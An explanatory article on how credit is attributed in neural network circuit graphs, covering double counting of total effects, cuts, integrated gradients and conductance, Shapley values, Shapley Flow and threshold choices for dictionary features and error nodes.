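When effects are linear, adding the nodes' total effects counts each route's contribution once for every listed node on it. In this example, the total effects sum to 7 although the output is 3, because the direct route carries 2 and passes through two of the listed nodes, while the route through the MLP layer carries 1 and passes through all three (2·2 + 3·1 = 7).

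Double counting doesn't affect how Marks and colleagues choose their nodes, because they compare each node's score with the threshold separately. But their summary diagram of the relative-clause circuit combines nodes into groups and shades each group by the sum of its members' effects. If a group contains a feature and a copy of it from the next layer, the sum includes the same influence twice and the group looks stronger than it is. Adding one feature's effects over token positions, as they do for free text, is safer because activations at the same place in the network but at different positions can't affect one another.

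Hanna and Ameisen used both kinds of effect to study how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". When they boosted the planning features but allowed only direct effects, the right article became less likely as often as it became more likely. They also added up the influence that flows through the planning features along all paths, and found more of it when the models correctly chose "an" than when they got it wrong. The share was never large, which Hanna and Ameisen attribute to features that carry a lot of influence but promote both articles equally.

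### Correcting an edge for longer routes

Software returns a gradient of 1.5 for r1 with respect to r0, meaning that a small increase in r0 raises r1 by 1.5 times as much. Of that 1.5, 0.5 goes through the MLP layer. If the graph also has edges from r0 to the MLP layer and from there to r1, giving the direct edge from r0 to r1 a weight of 1.5 would count the MLP route twice. Subtracting 0.5 leaves a weight of 1 for the direct edge. Since r0 is 2, the direct edge gets a credit of 1·2 = 2, and the MLP route gets 0.5·2 = 1.

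The same reasoning works for any upstream node u and downstream node d. Every route between them either goes straight there or has some last stop k, so the derivatives satisfy

total(u→d) = direct(u→d) + sum over k of total(u→k) · direct(k→d)

Moving the sum to the other side of the equation gives the direct effect. Marks and colleagues' 2024 preprint uses total(k→d) in place of direct(k→d). In models where attention feeds the MLP layer, this causes the double subtraction described earlier.

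GPT-2 small is a model of this type. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David describes a project that repeated the method on it and had to remove effects that would otherwise count twice. The corrections depend on the edge:

| Edge | Longer routes to subtract |
|---|---|
| Stream before the block → MLP layer | Through attention |
| Attention → stream after the block | Through the MLP layer |
| Stream before → stream after the block | Through attention, through the MLP layer, and through both in turn |

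In the earlier example of such a model, the total derivative was 2.1, and the three routes in the last row carry 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Subtracting each of these values once leaves the expected 1.

The project was meant to completely explain individual predictions, but David reports that it failed. For each of five prompts, the team looked at the highest-scoring feature just before the output. Only two of these features promoted GPT-2's top-ranked token, which was a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". After "Make America Great", the model gave "Again" a probability of 95 percent, but the top feature promoted capitalised transition words in general. Even in the two successful cases, the strongest features further upstream either had no clear meaning or promoted casual exclamations.

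David concludes that features from separate single-layer dictionaries can't be linked into full explanations, and that cross-layer dictionaries are probably necessary. Five prompts are too few to establish this, and the post doesn't separate the effect of feature quality from that of gradient estimate quality. The project does show that a graph without double counting can still be unreadable.

### Credit across a cut

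Credits that belong to edges can be added safely along a cut. A cut divides the graph into an upstream part, which contains the input, and a downstream part, which contains the output, so that every route crosses from one to the other exactly once. In the example, the edges have these credits:

```
input --3--> r0 --2------------> r1 --3--> output
               \--1--> MLP --1--/
```

Any cut through this graph has a total credit of 3. For example, the two edges that leave r0 carry 2 + 1, as do the two that enter r1. Each node also passes on exactly as much credit as it receives.

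The nodes r0 and MLP don't form a cut, because one is downstream of the other, and their total effects add up to 4 rather than 3. Their direct effects on r1 are 2 and 1, which add up to 3. In the unrolled residual stream, each vector in the sum likewise gets credit only for what it adds directly.

In the two-feature example, the features and the error form a cut through the activation. Their credits are 1, 2.2 and 0.8, which sum to 4, the value of m. The whole activation is also a cut by itself, with a credit of 4, so listing it alongside its parts doubles the total to 8. With a real dictionary, the bias also needs an entry if the activation is compared with zero. If it is compared with its value on a patch input, the bias gets no credit because it is the same on both inputs.

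The share of an effect that comes from errors is also well defined at a cut, and here it is 0.8/4 = 20 percent. Marks and colleagues noticed that a smaller share of the total effect was attributed to error nodes in circuits built with better SAEs, and suggested that this share could become a measure of SAE quality. Such a measure should compare features and errors at one cut at a time, because adding scores over all layers would count a feature again in each layer where it recurs.

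These sums are exact when effects are linear. If the output is instead r0 multiplied by the MLP output, or 2·1 = 2, blocking either route alone reduces the output to 0. Each route therefore has an effect of 2, and the two effects add up to 4, twice the output.

### Sharing one path through a nonlinear network

Integrated gradients can make the credits add up in a nonlinear network too, provided that every layer uses the same path. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, move the network's input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to its actual value. The credit that flows through a hidden neuron on the way is its conductance. They define it one input variable at a time, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, prove that it comes to something simpler. For a neuron y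 and very small steps,

conductance of y = sum over steps of (∂m/∂y) · (change in y during the step)

At each step along the path from the baseline to the actual input, the chain rule divides the whole change in m among the neurons of a layer, so their conductances add up to the total difference in m between the two inputs. In a transformer, this requires a complete cut, meaning a set of nodes that every path from the input to m passes through. The neurons of one MLP layer aren't enough, because the residual stream bypasses them.

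Like integrated gradients, conductance credits a neuron even if its effect levels off before the end of the path, where the gradient is zero.

The path affects how credit is divided. Suppose an input t rises from 0 to 1, two neurons compute a = t and b = t², and m = a·b. Conductance follows the curve that a and b trace as t rises, and gives 1/3 of the credit to a and 2/3 to b. Moving a and b in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives them 1/2 each. In both cases the credit adds up to 1, the total change in m.

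Marks and colleagues compute integrated gradients along a separate straight path at each location, from the node's patch value to its clean value. If all the parts of an activation move together along that path, their scores add up to the effect of moving the whole activation. But a node may pass on more or less credit than it receives, because the locations upstream and downstream of it use different paths.

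Even when credits add up over a whole layer, they may not predict the effect of removing only part of it. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They took the 10 percent of neurons in a layer whose values differed most from the baseline, reset them to the baseline, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. Conductance did no better than multiplying each neuron's gradient by its difference from the baseline, which gives scores that aren't guaranteed to add up. DeepLIFT, whose scores add up but follow different rules for dividing credit, had an average error 8 percent lower than conductance in one layer and 43 percent lower in another. However, DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

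When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed single filters (groups of related neurons) from an image classifier, the effects had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation. They argue that removing filters one at a time favours gradient times activation because the two measure nearly the same thing. Conductance did better when they used the scores to choose filters for a new classifier. With only five filters, accuracy averaged 69 percent for conductance and 57 percent for gradient times activation. So a score that is good at dividing the credit for an output can be less good at predicting the effect of removing one node.

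### When a whole differs from the sum of its parts

Conductance treats the credit of a group as the sum of its members' credits. The effect of removing a group can be larger or smaller than the sum of the effects of removing its members. Let a = b = 1, and let removal set a value to 0:

| Output | Effect of removing a | Effect of removing b | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
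| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If two parts of a component combine through a max, either is enough on its own, as when one attention head compensates for the loss of another. A search that tests one node at a time would then discard both parts but keep the component that contains them. If they combine through a min, the output needs both, so removing either part has as much effect as removing the whole component. A component's effect can therefore differ from the sum of its parts' effects even when all of them are measured correctly.

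Integrated gradients don't determine how to divide credit in this example. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a and b are always equal, and neither max nor min has a well-defined gradient where its two inputs are equal.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, adds the players one at a time, credits each with the change it makes on joining, and averages over all possible orders. When the output is the max of two parts, whichever part joins first raises it from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. When the output is the min, only the second part to join raises it from 0 to 1. Each part averages 0.5 in both cases, so the credits add up to the effect of the pair. But someone who sees only these credits can't tell whether removing one part would lower the output by 1, as with min, or leave it unchanged, as with max.

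Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features at each token position, which gives more than 10³⁰ possible sets of features at a single position. In practice, researchers estimate the values by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which features can be added.

### A node and its own parts as players

Calculating a Shapley value requires the output for every set of players. Suppose the players are feature 1, feature 2, the error and the whole activation from the two-feature example. One set contains the activation and feature 2 but not feature 1 or the error. For this set, the activation would have to be (2, 1) while its parts add up to (0.6, 0.8). No such state exists, so neither the output for this set nor the Shapley value is defined.

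Treating the whole as a separate downstream copy, x_out, makes every set of players possible. An absent player has the value zero, and x_out, when present, is the sum of whichever parts are present. A part then changes m only if it joins after x_out, which happens in half of the orders.

| Player | Credit without x_out | Credit with x_out | Credit with x_out and one more copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
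| Feature 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| Error | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Downstream copies | – | 2 | 2.67 |

Every column adds up to 4, but feature 2 loses two thirds of its credit just because the graph has two more nodes along the same path. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) makes the same objection to an existing method, in which variables lose importance simply because the graph also includes variables downstream of them.

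Another way to avoid impossible sets is to infer the values of absent players from those that are present. If the whole activation is present, for example, its parts take their actual values. Wang and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a model that predicts survival from health records. For one person, the method made age look protective (a credit of −0.26), although death rates in the data rise with age. In some orders, the method inferred too high an age from the person's blood magnesium. Adding the true age then lowered the predicted risk, and age received credit for the decrease. A method that varied age independently gave age a credit of +0.10.

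### Dividing credit among edges

Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by giving credit to edges instead of nodes. Their method, Shapley Flow, starts with every variable at its baseline value. It follows one route at a time from the input to the output, and each edge passes on its source node's new value. Every edge on the route gets credit for the resulting change in the output. At a fork, the method finishes all the routes down one branch before starting the next. It then averages the credit over the possible branch orders.

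The credits add up to the full change in the output across every cut, and each node between the input and the output passes on as much credit as it receives. Wang and colleagues prove that no other method satisfies their full set of conditions, which also require an edge to have the same credit whichever cut one uses. In a linear network, the order makes no difference, so a single pass gives the exact answer, which for r0 and the MLP layer is the division into 2 and 1. Adding a node in the middle of a route no longer dilutes the credit, because the edges before and after it carry the same amount.

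Following one branch at a time also keeps the credit given to a component consistent with the credit given to its features. Suppose the output is the maximum of three features, all equal to 1, where two belong to component A and the third belongs to component B.

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with the components as players | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values with the features as players | 1/3 + 1/3 | 1/3 |
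| Shapley Flow, one component at a time | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose two groups of features, A and B, each get half the credit. If A is then split into its individual features, ordinary Shapley values reduce B's share, while Shapley Flow divides A's half among those features and leaves B's share unchanged. For tree-shaped graphs, Shapley Flow gives the same results as the Owen value, an older rule for dividing credit among players in groups. The drawback is that someone has to choose the groups, and moving a feature from A to B would change the credits even though the network stayed the same.

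Blood pressure in the health records is a real example of a whole and its parts. Wang and colleagues' graph has one node for it and separate nodes for the systolic and diastolic readings. For the same person as before, assigning credit at the model's inputs gives the two readings −0.05 and −0.04 and the combined node 0. Assigning credit as far upstream as possible gives the combined node −0.14 and both readings 0. The credit for age also changes, from 0.10 to 0.16, because some of its influence passes through blood pressure. This accounts for most of the gap between −0.09, the total for the two readings, and −0.14. The two assignments are different cuts through the same graph, so adding −0.14 to −0.09 would count most of the influence of blood pressure twice.

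The graph also has edges for relations that hold by definition. Pulse pressure, for example, is systolic minus diastolic pressure. Drawing such a relation as an arrow causes no problems when dividing credit, as long as the arrow runs one way and nobody lists the result as an independent cause.

Wang and colleagues drew their graph by hand for 18 measurements and averaged over 10,000 orderings. Doing the same for an expanded graph, with features and an error at every layer and position, would take far more computation. It would also need a rule for what happens to the error when a feature changes.

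### Comparing a number with a vector

Marks and colleagues apply the same threshold to features and error vectors. A feature's score comes from changing one number, whereas an error's score adds up the contributions of all its entries. If the threshold is 0.1 and 50 features each have an effect of 0.01, all 50 would be discarded. If the dictionary lacked those features, their effects would be part of the error, which would score 0.5 and be kept. So a threshold can keep an unlabelled error node but discard the labelled features that would have replaced it.

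Contributions can also cancel inside an error vector, so a score of zero means only that the vector as a whole doesn't affect m. If m = x₁ + 2·x₂, as before, and the error is (0.4, −0.2), the first entry raises m by 0.4 and the second lowers it by 0.4. The error scores 0 and drops out of the graph. Removing it leaves m unchanged, but if another downstream node depends only on the first entry, that node's input changes by 0.4.

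Adding up the absolute contributions of the entries (0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8) is an unreliable way to avoid cancellation in the residual stream, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If the axes are rotated so that one points along the gradient (1, 2), the error has no component on that axis, and every entry contributes 0. The length of the error multiplied by the length of the gradient stays the same under any rotation. Here it is √0.2 · √5 = 1, the largest effect that an error of this length could have had on m. Reporting this product alongside the score would distinguish a negligible error from a large one that happens to cancel.

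### How the count of nodes depends on their size

A threshold also treats features differently depending on how finely the dictionary divides them. In the two-feature example, a threshold of 0.9 keeps both features and drops the error:

| Dictionary | Credits of the nodes | Credit kept at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2.2, error 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Feature 2 missing | 1, error 3 | 4 |
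| Feature 2 split into four equal parts | 1, 0.55 (four times), error 0.8 | 1 |

The network is the same in all three rows, but the dictionary with a missing feature looks best because its large error passes the threshold, and the most detailed dictionary looks worst. Comparing circuits by node count has the same weakness, since a circuit can have few nodes just because each node is large.

The choice between single-layer and cross-layer dictionaries also affects how credit is divided among nodes. In many models, residual stream vectors grow longer from layer to layer and layer normalisation scales them back down, so a signal loses influence unless later layers amplify it. Ameisen and colleagues observed that single-layer dictionaries represent this amplification with a separate feature in each of many layers, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it all with one feature.

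To prune their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues rank all nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until these make up 80 percent of the summed influence. The sum counts a path's influence once for each node on it, so a path that carries a tenth of the influence on the output adds 0.1 if it has one feature but 0.7 if it has seven. The remaining nodes therefore don't necessarily account for 80 percent of the output, and Ameisen and colleagues offer that interpretation only as a very rough one. The repeated counting doesn't affect the ranking, which in tests on 20 prompts predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

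Some simplified diagrams combine features into groups and account for paths inside a group. The edge from one group to another is an average over the features in the receiving group, weighted by how much of each feature's input comes from outside that group. Suppose the receiving group has two features. The first gets all its input from outside and has an incoming edge of 0.5. The second gets 80 percent of its input from the first and has an incoming edge of 0.1. A plain average would give 0.3, but the weighted average is (1·0.5 + 0.2·0.1)/1.2 ≈ 0.43, because the second feature mostly passes on what the first has already received.

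Double counting can affect experiments as well as sums. Suppose a cross-layer feature adds 1 to the MLP output at layer 2 and 0.5 at layer 3, and the original layer 3 produces its 0.5 in response to the change at layer 2. If a researcher adds both amounts while the model runs, layer 3 still responds with its own 0.5, so the total is 2 instead of 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding the layers at those values, up to a chosen layer. The experiment then can't show how the layers in that range would have responded to one another.
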